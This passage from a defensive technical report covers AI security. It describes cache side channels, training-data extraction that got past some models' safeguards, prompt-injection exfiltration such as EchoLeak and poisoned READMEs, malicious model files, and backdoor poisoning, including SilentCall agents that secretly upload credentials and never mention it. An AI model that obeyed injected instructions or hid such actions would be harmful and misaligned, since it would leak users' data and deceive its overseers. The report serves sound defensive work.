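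Users can switch streaming off where the service allows it. An observer then learns little more than the length of the answer and how long it took, but the user has to wait for the whole answer. Microsoft also suggests a VPN, which adds protection on an untrusted local network, but the user has to trust the VPN's operator.

### What a shared cache reveals

Before a model can write its first token, the server must process the whole prompt. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions, so servers cache the intermediate results for that text and reuse them. A request whose opening is already in the cache gets its first token sooner. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that this shortens the wait by up to 73%. If customers share the cache, one customer can send guessed text and learn from the delay whether another recently sent the same text.

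The attacker can also recover an unknown text one word at a time. Suppose a secret consists of eight words, each from a list of four. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible secrets, but the attacker needs at most 32 guesses, because they can test the four candidates for the first word, keep the one that matches the cache, and move on to the second.

In late 2024, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 providers and found caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache among all customers. Most providers have since limited sharing to a single account or organisation. A router can undo this protection, because it often forwards all its customers' requests through its own account with the provider. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. All three kept customers' caches separate when Fahey contacted them directly, but not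 when he used the default mode of the router OpenRouter. In that mode, Groq reported cached text for every prompt that a different customer had sent first, while OpenAI did so for 4.8%. The leak disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider key to the router.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings they tested. Those 12 carried about a third of the token volume in the sample. On one route, they tried the eight-word attack on a secret of their own and recovered every word. They did not need to measure time because the provider reported how many tokens came from the cache. The attack took 258 requests, including controls to rule out false matches, and would take 98,370 with 2,048 candidates for each word. In other trials, it failed because a request found no cached text to compare. An attacker can quite easily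 confirm that someone is using a known document or prompt, and can recover short secrets in a predictable format, but long free text is much harder to recover.

Giving each customer a separate cache closes the channel but slows responses and raises costs. Yan and Zhang found that it increased the median wait for the first token by roughly 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters. For a router, Sun and colleagues estimated that full separation would multiply the cost of input by 2.29 to 3.14. Sharing only the public opening of the prompt and separating everything after it would add 1.7% to 2.5%, but the provider would have to enforce a label for each of the router's customers, and none of the providers they measured offered that.

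Another defence keeps the shared cache but hides the time it saves. The server reuses stored results but delays the answer until it would have been ready without them. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, built such a system and tested it on eight model servers. An attacker could tell a cached prompt from an uncached one about 99% of the time without the defence and at most about 54% of the time with it, where guessing gives 50%. The system kept up to 98% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing, compared with about 95% when each account had its own cache.

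Sun and Xiao also question whether the account is the right boundary for sharing a cache. Everyone in a company may use the same account, including agents that read outside documents. An agent that follows hostile instructions in one of those documents could probe the cache for other people's prompts, and the provider would treat it like any other user of the account.

### What a model repeats from its training data

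A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out, usually by supplying the preceding words. A short match is weak evidence of memorisation, since a competent model will produce many common phrases without having memorised the passage. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the accepted minimum length for a match as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) adds that researchers should run the same test on comparable text that the model never saw. If the model reproduces the unseen text equally often, it is probably copying from the prompt.

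The largest extractions from commercial models involve books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. Most of their attempts with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and all four models are now old.

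Another study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reports that models recited up to 85–90% of a book after further training on other books. Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, disputes this figure. The figure counts matches of only five words, pools them over 100 attempts for each excerpt, and comes from prompts with detailed summaries that may contain the book's own wording. Without a test on unseen books, nobody can tell how many of the matches came from memory. Cooper accepts the study's much longer matches, some hundreds of words long, as real extraction.

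Popular books are an extreme case of memorisation. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization* that a book's popularity predicts how much of it a model will reproduce, probably because popular books have many copies online and so appear more often in training data. A private letter that appears once is at much lower risk. Estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) put the share of training passages that language models memorise at 0.1% to 10%.

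The danger is greater for an organisation that fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on its own records. A customer's details may appear in hundreds of emails and database exports. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply once a piece of information has appeared often enough, but that the threshold varies widely between models and even between training runs. An organisation therefore can't pick a safe number of repetitions in advance and has to test the finished model.

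Removing duplicates from the training data is the obvious remedy and takes little effort. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often. Some memorisation remains, and the same fact can survive in differently worded documents. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found much lower memorisation rates than in Google's earlier models, and no personal information in the memorised outputs. It also found about 24 times as much approximate memorisation as exact memorisation, so a filter that blocks only exact copies would miss most memorised text.

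Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result of training by no more than a set amount. In symbols:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Developers provide this guarantee by limiting how far each training example can move the weights and adding random noise to every update. Suppose a model trained without a certain record would have a one-in-a-million chance of writing it out. With ε = 2, training on the record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, ignoring δ.

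The guarantee weakens quickly if the data contains duplicate records. For a record that appears ten times, the factor grows from e² to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Developers still have to remove duplicates for the guarantee to be useful.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. Google's tests detected no memorisation in it, but it was less useful than models trained without differential privacy. The technique also protects only the training data, not a document that a user pastes into a prompt or that an agent opens while it works.

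### Agents that read private data and outside text

An agent can leak such a document through prompt injection. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the hostile instruction into the conversation, from indirect injection, such as the hidden text in the job applicant's CV. Indirect injection is the main threat to confidentiality because the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account.

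Marking outside text as untrusted does not reliably stop a model from following instructions in it, because the model receives the marks as more tokens. The model has learned to prefer the operator's instructions, but the computer does not enforce that preference, so an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version works.

Malicious instructions need not look suspicious. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in README files, which explain how to install software. An agent installing software is supposed to follow these files. A commercial agent with access to a computer sent private files to the attacker in up to 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people in a user study noticed the planted instructions, and none of 18 automatic detectors caught them reliably without also flagging too many harmless files.

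EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows how such an attack works in an office. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and files, and published it in June 2025. The attacker sends the victim an email that contains instructions for the assistant but reads like a message to a person. Later, the victim asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, and Copilot's search finds both the attacker's email and confidential documents. The model follows the email's instructions and writes confidential details into a web address in its answer. The victim's software loads that address automatically, as it would for a picture, which sends the details to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything.

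The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its rule for removing outside links and its list of permitted websites. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The fix closed this route, but the model still read outside text and private files together.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

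Other researchers reply that a system can be safe even if its model is not. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this kind of theft needs an agent with three abilities: reading private data, reading text from outsiders, and sending information out. If the agent lacks any one of them, the attacker gets nothing. For example, an assistant that searches the company's files can work without web access, and one that reads incoming mail can work without being able to send anything. But many people want an agent precisely so that it can read a message, look something up and reply. It is also easy to overlook a way for an agent to send data out, such as loading a picture.

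*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design, called CaMeL, that keeps all three abilities and tracks where each piece of data came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's address in yesterday's meeting notes and send the client a report. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to open the notes, find the address and send the report. A second model extracts the address from the notes, but it has no tools and cannot change the program. Ordinary software runs the program, labels every value with its origin, and checks the labels against the organisation's rules before sending anything. If an outsider could have edited the notes, for instance, the software can refuse to send a confidential report to an address that came from them, or ask the user first.

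On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Someone has to write the rules, and users who see too many approval requests will start to accept them without reading them.

The software that enforces the rules matters more than separating the model that reads outside text from the model with tools. The separation achieves little if the first model can pass free-form instructions to the second. Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether 18 models would run malicious software on their own machine. Fifteen did when the command was in a document they retrieved, and all 18 did when it came from another agent.

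CaMeL also protects actions better than it protects answers. In the recruiter example, it could stop a hostile CV from making the agent email the other applications to a stranger, but not from causing the second model to report that the applicant is suitable. David C's pessimism is therefore justified for the content of answers, but a careful design can remove most of the risk of theft through an agent's tools, with moderate drawbacks.

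### A procedure for an organisation

An organisation can deal with these leaks in the following order, starting with the measures that do not depend on anyone else's software.

1. Decide what no outside model may receive. Passwords and access keys belong on this list, because they are short enough to leak through almost any channel. For conversations whose topic alone could harm someone, use a model on the organisation's own machines, or at least switch streaming off and choose a provider that pads its traffic.

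2. Keep private records out of training where possible. A model can look up a record when it needs one, and the database can check whether the user has permission to see it. If fine-tuning is necessary, remove duplicates first and add a few invented records, some of them once and others many times. Then try to extract the invented records from the finished model. If they come out, real ones probably will too.

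3. Separate groups that should not see each other's prompts. Find out whether the provider shares its cache within a project, a workspace or the whole organisation, and divide the accounts accordingly. When using a router, supply the organisation's own provider key.

4. List what each agent can read and every way in which it can send something out, including links, pictures and search queries. If it can read both private data and outside text, block the ways out or put ordinary software in control of them. Human approval helps only if the person sees the destination and the exact content, and the README experiment suggests that people should not be the only safeguard.

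5. Log every document an agent opens, every tool it uses, and every address it contacts, in order and with times. Store the logs where the agent cannot change them. They will contain some of the same secrets as the conversations, so restrict who can read them and delete them on a schedule.

6. Look for the signs that each kind of leak would leave. A theft through prompt injection may show up as a connection to an unfamiliar address shortly after the agent read something from outside. A decoy file that nobody has a reason to open can make this easier to spot. Cache probing produces many requests that begin identically and then differ by a word or two, but they come from the attacker's account, so usually only the provider or the router can see them. Someone who merely listens to encrypted traffic leaves no trace at all, and no amount of logging will reveal it.

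## Checking a model file before it is loaded

People who run a model on their own machines usually start from files that someone else made and uploaded to a model hub. A careful user takes these steps, in this order, before putting a new model to work:

1. Pin the exact version. A name on a hub points to whatever its owner uploaded last. Each upload also has its own identifier, and a program that asks for the identifier keeps getting the same files.
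2. Compare the hash with one obtained by another route, such as the developer's own website or a colleague who downloaded the model months ago.
3. Verify the signature, and check that the signer is the developer and not just anyone with a valid key.
4. Read the provenance record, if there is one, and check that it names the expected data, code and build service.
5. Load the weights from a format that cannot carry code.
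6. Do the first run on an isolated machine that has no network connection, passwords or private data.

The second step helps only if the two routes are independent. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, found the same Phi-3.5 model weights in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and in three uploads on Hugging Face. Only two of the uploads matched the library file byte for byte. Someone who compared hashes across these sites would have learned only that one uploader had copied another.

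### What to check besides the weights

A downloaded model is a folder or package with several parts. A change to any part in this table can alter the recruiter's scores while the hash of the weights stays the same:

| Part | What it does | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered tokens and back | Swap the entries for "yes" and "no", which reverses answers on the screen |
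| Configuration | Sets how the software assembles and runs the model | Change default settings, or exploit a flaw in the software |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions and user text into one sequence | Add a sentence that favours certain applicants |
| Loader code | Reads the files and builds the model | Do anything the user's account can do |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of trained numbers to the weights | Retrain the model's judgement |

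An adapter can be tiny. If *W* is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the software computes with

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapter holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*, but it can shift every number in the table.

The chat template can matter as much as the weights. Patodiya tested two community copies of a DeepSeek coding model that came without a template, so Ollama supplied a generic one. The copies solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks, but they solved 98 and 101 with the template that the model's developers had documented. This was an accident, but an attacker could do something similar on purpose. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites backdoors that researchers built in the chat template without changing the weights.

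Tokenizer settings can also go wrong without any obvious sign. Some of the library's files do not specify how to split text before looking up tokens, so the software falls back on a general rule. For one small DeepSeek model, this changed 6% to 8% of the tokens in the prompt. The model scored very badly, but other models with the same omission worked, so Patodiya did not settle on a cause.

### Files that run code

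Most AI developers work in Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data, which Python carries out as it reads the file. The instructions can look up a function by name and call it. This lets Python rebuild complicated objects, but it also lets a pickle file run system commands. The usual format of PyTorch, the main library for training models, is basically a compressed pickle file, according to the security company ReversingLabs.

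In February 2025 ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious pickle files that the hub's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, records that the files contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's machine and takes commands from it. The scanner had trouble scanning damaged pickle files, but Python still runs the instructions that come before the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report, and the scanner now looks for threats in damaged files too. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an attack on real users.

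Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out instructions that could run when the file is loaded. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The software copies these numbers into memory. The format covers only the weights, but it is a better defence than scanning, because a scanner has to recognise every way of hiding a command.

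Malicious code can be in a script that accompanies a model rather than in the model's weights. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a fake OpenAI model from May 2026. The uploader copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word, but told users to run an extra script. The script printed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum. The function instead fetched a command from a public website and ran it. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

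The fake model reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names in two patterns that looked automatically generated. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. Pinning the version would not have helped much, because the attacker could change the command on the outside website without changing any file on the hub. Checking the signer's identity would have helped, since the attacker could not sign as OpenAI.

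A flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, let an attacker run code without even the extra script. Adding one field to a model's configuration file made the library download and run code from another repository. According to the official record of the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, published by the CVE Program as *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the attack bypassed the setting with which users refuse outside code and gave the victim no sign of it. The record rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, and an assessment attached two days after publication lists no known exploitation.

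The official record lists all versions of Hugging Face Transformers before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, gives a narrower range in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*: versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only with an optional package called kernels. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code path to the release that introduced it. The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads before the fix came out in March 2026, while kernels had only about 1.7 million. The kernels figure is a better guide to exposure, though neither figure counts machines, and automated systems download the same package many times. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

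Safetensors does not protect against this flaw, because the dangerous field is in the configuration. Updating the library does protect against it, as does running the model offline the first time, because the library then cannot fetch the attacker's code. During that run, the user can also watch for the signs that Tan and colleagues list: attempts to connect to the network, unexpected new processes and unexpected changes to files. The absence of these signs is weak evidence of safety, though. The program in the fake OpenAI model checked for virtual machines and analysis tools, which people often use for such tests. The main purpose of isolating the run is to leave malicious code nothing to steal.

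### Signing a model

Because a model has many parts, a developer needs one signature that covers all of them. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from a second industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the procedure:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel.
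2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, in a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. The user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. Every file has to match.

If someone alters the recruiter's chat template, its hash no longer matches and the check fails. If someone adds a script to the folder, the listed files still match, so the user should also reject any file the manifest does not list.

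A developer who signs with a long-lived secret key has to guard it for years, and a thief who gets the key can sign anything. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign without keeping such a key. The developer logs in with an ordinary account or through an automated build system, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties that identity to a new key. The developer signs with the key and discards it. Sigstore also adds the signature to a public log that nobody can edit undetected. An intruder who takes over the account can still sign a malicious model, but this leaves an entry in the log, which the real developer will find only by checking.

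The user has to decide whose signature to accept, because the people behind the fake privacy filter could have added a valid signature under their own name. The user also needs a trustworthy copy of the developer's certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's own service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three, so it is safer to get the certificate separately and keep it for later downloads.

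NVIDIA signs models just before publication, but CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. A second signature at publication is still useful, because comparing the two shows whether the model changed in between.

### What a provenance record adds

In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders inserted code into the process that built the company's product, and SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers. Checking the signature alone cannot reveal such an attack. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording which service built a file, from which inputs and with which settings. Level 1 requires this record to exist, level 2 requires the build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the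 code it is building, so that a compromised build cannot forge its own record.

For a trained model, Tan and colleagues propose recording the versions and hashes of the datasets, the training code, the software libraries, the main training settings, the type of chip and the hashes of the finished files. A company can then enforce rules automatically, such as refusing any model trained on a dataset it has not approved. The record is still a claim by whoever signed it. CoSAI responds that users choose whose claims to believe and stop trusting a signer who turns out to have made a false one.

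Adoption of model signing is uneven. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer launched the first stable version of the signing library in April 2025, and NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Records of how a file was made are sparse among the copies that people most often download to run locally. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for one popular format. Of these, 19 named the version of the conversion software in their descriptions. None fully recorded how that software had been built, although the build can change the resulting file.

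### How long hashing takes

Hashing time is proportional to model size. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing takes several minutes for 100 GB on an ordinary processor and tens of minutes for models near one terabyte. They also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second. A 400 GB model would take roughly 15 minutes by the first estimate and about two to five by the second. Both are short compared with the download, which takes almost an hour at a gigabit a second.

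Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose hashing the model on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs it, which they say cuts the time from minutes to seconds. The speed is likely to be limited by how fast the data can be moved. At their figure of 32 GB a second for the link between a computer's main memory and its GPU, moving 400 GB takes at least 12.5 seconds, plus any delay in reading it from disk. The time saved would matter to a company that checks dozens of large models a day, but little to someone who checks one a month.

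Hashing the weights on the GPU, where they will run, also leaves less opportunity for tampering. If the main processor checks the file and the GPU loads it later, an intruder can alter the weights in between. An outsider who wants proof that the GPU did the check needs a report signed by the hardware (attestation), which the proposed system could not yet provide for GPUs.

### Quantised copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the file that the developer signed. A converter makes the copy by rounding the weights from 16 bits each to between 2 and 8, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A popular format for these copies is GGUF, from the open-source project llama.cpp. The copy has a different hash from the original, so the developer's signature does not cover it.

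Whoever converts a model, usually a third party, can sign the converted copy, but the signature would be just as valid if they had planted a backdoor in it. To confirm that the copy came from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same weights.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. The publisher had disclosed more than usual: the full-precision model, the version of the conversion software and the calibration data. From this information alone, they reproduced one file. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven on a machine with an Intel-type processor and five on one with an Arm processor.

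The first missing detail was the exact precision of each table of weights. Publishers keep some tables at higher precision even in files with a 4-bit label such as "Q4_K_M", and their choices did not always match the software's standard recipe. For the smallest model, the standard recipes reproduced none of the 23 available versions, but using the publisher's actual choices reproduced them all.

The second was how the conversion software rounds. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single operation, rounding once instead of twice. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. In two operations, it rounds the product 1.0201 to 1.02 and gets 0, while in one operation it gets 0.0001. Differences this small can change the scale that the converter picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. When a build setting was used to turn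 off the combined operation, both types of machine produced identical files in all four formats that Liu and Tsai compared, with no measurable loss of quality. By September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this setting the default.

Calibration data was harder to reproduce. It consists of statistics, gathered by running the model on sample text, that the converter uses to identify which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed them from the same text, but none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and the tiny differences altered 141 of the model's 335 tables after conversion. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration data along with its hash.

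A checker who cannot get an exact match might accept a copy that is close enough. Liu and Tsai measured how much an attacker could hide in such a copy. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small changes scattered at random could pass as ordinary rounding differences. Fewer changes can have more effect if they are chosen carefully. By slightly altering the numbers for a single token, the two researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The attack worked on two of three prompts. A check that required an exact match would have caught a change to even one weight.

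Checking a random sample of the copy is too likely to miss a small change to replace checking the whole file. By the rule of thumb for clean checks, finding one changed block in a million takes about three million checks if the same block can be drawn more than once, and requires checking nearly the whole file if each block is drawn only once.

A copy can also match exactly and still not work. Patodiya tested all 305 eligible coding files in Ollama's official library and found seven (2.3%) that solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, even though less compressed versions of the same models worked. Five of the seven exactly matched Patodiya's own conversions of the original weights, so nobody had corrupted or tampered with them. The converter had rounded the weights heavily without calibration data. For one Qwen model, adding calibration data raised the number of tasks solved from zero to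 between 76 and 113 at three of the four affected precision levels. Ollama's library was still serving the five files unchanged in October 2026, two months after the first test.

Patodiya proposes a quick test of 15 programming tasks, which takes about 30 seconds on a consumer GPU. None of 66 sampled files that passed it turned out to be broken. A user can run the same kind of test after the isolated first load, using the finished system's chat template and tasks that resemble the intended use. The test catches accidental damage but can miss a backdoor that stays inactive while it runs.

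A conversion done without tampering can still produce a harmful copy. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) shows how to prepare an original model that behaves well at full precision but badly after rounding to GGUF. Anyone who repeats the conversion gets the same harmful file, so the check passes. The attack may take some skill, since Liu and Tsai could not get it to work in a preliminary trial on a small model.

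### Verifying the training run

Repeating the conversion ties a copy to its original. The same idea could in principle tie the original to its training data and code, but repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the first one. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed repeating only parts of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the settings and the order in which the model saw the data. A verifier picks some intervals, starts from the saved weights *Wₜ*, repeats the training steps and obtains its own version *W*′ₜ₊₁ of the next saved weights. The interval passes if

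distance(*W*′ₜ₊₁, *Wₜ*₊₁) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance for rounding differences.

How much training the verifier must repeat depends on what it wants to catch. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and an attacker has tampered with 10 of them. The verifier has to repeat about 260 randomly chosen intervals, or a quarter of the training, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10. Jia and colleagues instead check the intervals in which the weights changed most, which takes less computation but lets an attacker avoid attention by making small changes. The verifier also needs saved copies of the model, and 1,000 copies of a one-terabyte model fill a petabyte. Each copy is another target for thieves, and the verifier needs access to training data that the developer may want to keep secret.

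Rounding is the harder obstacle, because repeating a training interval on different hardware produces weights close to the saved ones but seldom identical. The tolerance δ therefore cannot be zero, and attackers can exploit it. Two later papers, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), showed how to forge records that pass the check with less work than honest training.

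Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for a tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). Their trainer computes at higher precision than it needs and then rounds the results, which removes most hardware differences. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two machines might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded and the verifier rounds the same way. The method reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU, for models with up to 117 million parameters. A one-terabyte model with 16-bit weights has more than 4,000 times as many parameters, and its training is spread over thousands of chips that also have to add up their results in a fixed order. For now, exact verification is realistic for small models and short fine-tuning runs, while users of the largest models have to rely on the developer's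 records.

### Thompson's compiler

Even a fully verified training run would leave a problem that Ken Thompson described in 1984 in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns readable source code into a program a computer can run. Thompson first changed a compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, the result would accept a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The clean source code would still produce a compromised compiler, which would produce a compromised login program.

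That compiler would have passed a signature check, and its hash would have matched the publisher's. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling later provided a partial answer. It uses a second, unrelated compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source code, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final version is identical to it, bit for bit. This works because a compiler can produce the same output every time. Large models have no equivalent check, because training one again gives different weights.

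Training data is to a model what source code is to a program, but there is too much of it for people to read. A few poisoned documents among billions could therefore go undetected by all six checks before loading, even if the model's signature is genuine and its provenance record is accurate. Repeating the training exactly would not expose them either, because the new model would learn the same hidden behaviour. Google makes the same reservation about its signing library, whose guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the systems that trained the model.

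## Testing a model for behaviour planted in training

Checks on the file and the training run cannot reveal a backdoor that came from poisoned data, so a user has to look for it in the finished model. A backdoor's trigger is the input that sets it off. Researchers describe a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model misbehaves, and its false trigger rate, which is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model misbehaves. An attacker wants the first rate close to 100%, and the second close to zero so that nobody discovers the behaviour by accident.

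### How a backdoor gets in

Public web pages are the easiest way for an outsider to get poisoned text into a model's training data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

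The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a predictor would have to choose between at each step. An increase of 50 is enough for a reader to notice, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not weaken the effect.

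Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents to plant.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the second question in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to work as coding agents. When the system date was in 2026, the agents ran the command the user needed and also uploaded the user's credentials to an attacker. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests with this trigger and never mentioned the upload in their replies. The original model, shown the same upload in its own history, mentioned it in more than 90% of replies. The agents had learned to stay silent from training conversations in which the replies didn't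 mention the upload.

Across 161 training runs, the smaller model never learned a backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but it usually did from about 1,000. An attacker also had to avoid using too many. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 backdoored models uploaded credentials on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise.

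Companies often get fine-tuning data from contractors, vendors or public collections, and any of these can supply poisoned examples. They also collect it automatically, by recording a strong "teacher" model as it browses websites or uses tools and then training a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed how to poison such recordings without editing the dataset directly. The attacker hides a trigger and an injected instruction in a web page. When the teacher visits the page, it follows the instruction, and the recording goes into the training data. The student then learns to take the harmful action whenever it sees the trigger.

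In one experiment, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 200 of about 4,000 recordings in this way. They also tested poisoned datasets and base models that already had a backdoor. All three methods worked, and a small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. Four guardrail models meant to spot harmful behaviour did not stop the attack.

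An insider has the most options. An employee with access to the training run can add poisoned examples, edit the weights directly, or tamper with the random numbers that training uses. The last two methods leave no poisoned document to find.

### Why filtering the text can miss the cause

Developers can search training data for gibberish, suspicious commands or repeated phrases. This works only if the text contains some sign of the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite an indirect attack from 2025 that optimised training texts so that a model learned chosen responses to certain prompts, even though neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the data.

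A model's output can also pass on traits that are invisible in the text to a model trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became fond of owls too. The same method also passed on harmful tendencies.

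The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when their base models differed. This is probably because the teacher's weights leave slight statistical patterns in the numbers it chooses, and learning to imitate those choices moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher in other respects too. Filtering the data for references to owls would not help, so a developer needs to record which model generated each dataset and discard data from a compromised teacher even if every line looks harmless.

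These experiments mostly concerned general traits. A behaviour that depends on a secret trigger may be harder to pass on this way, because it is not active when the teacher produces ordinary output.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

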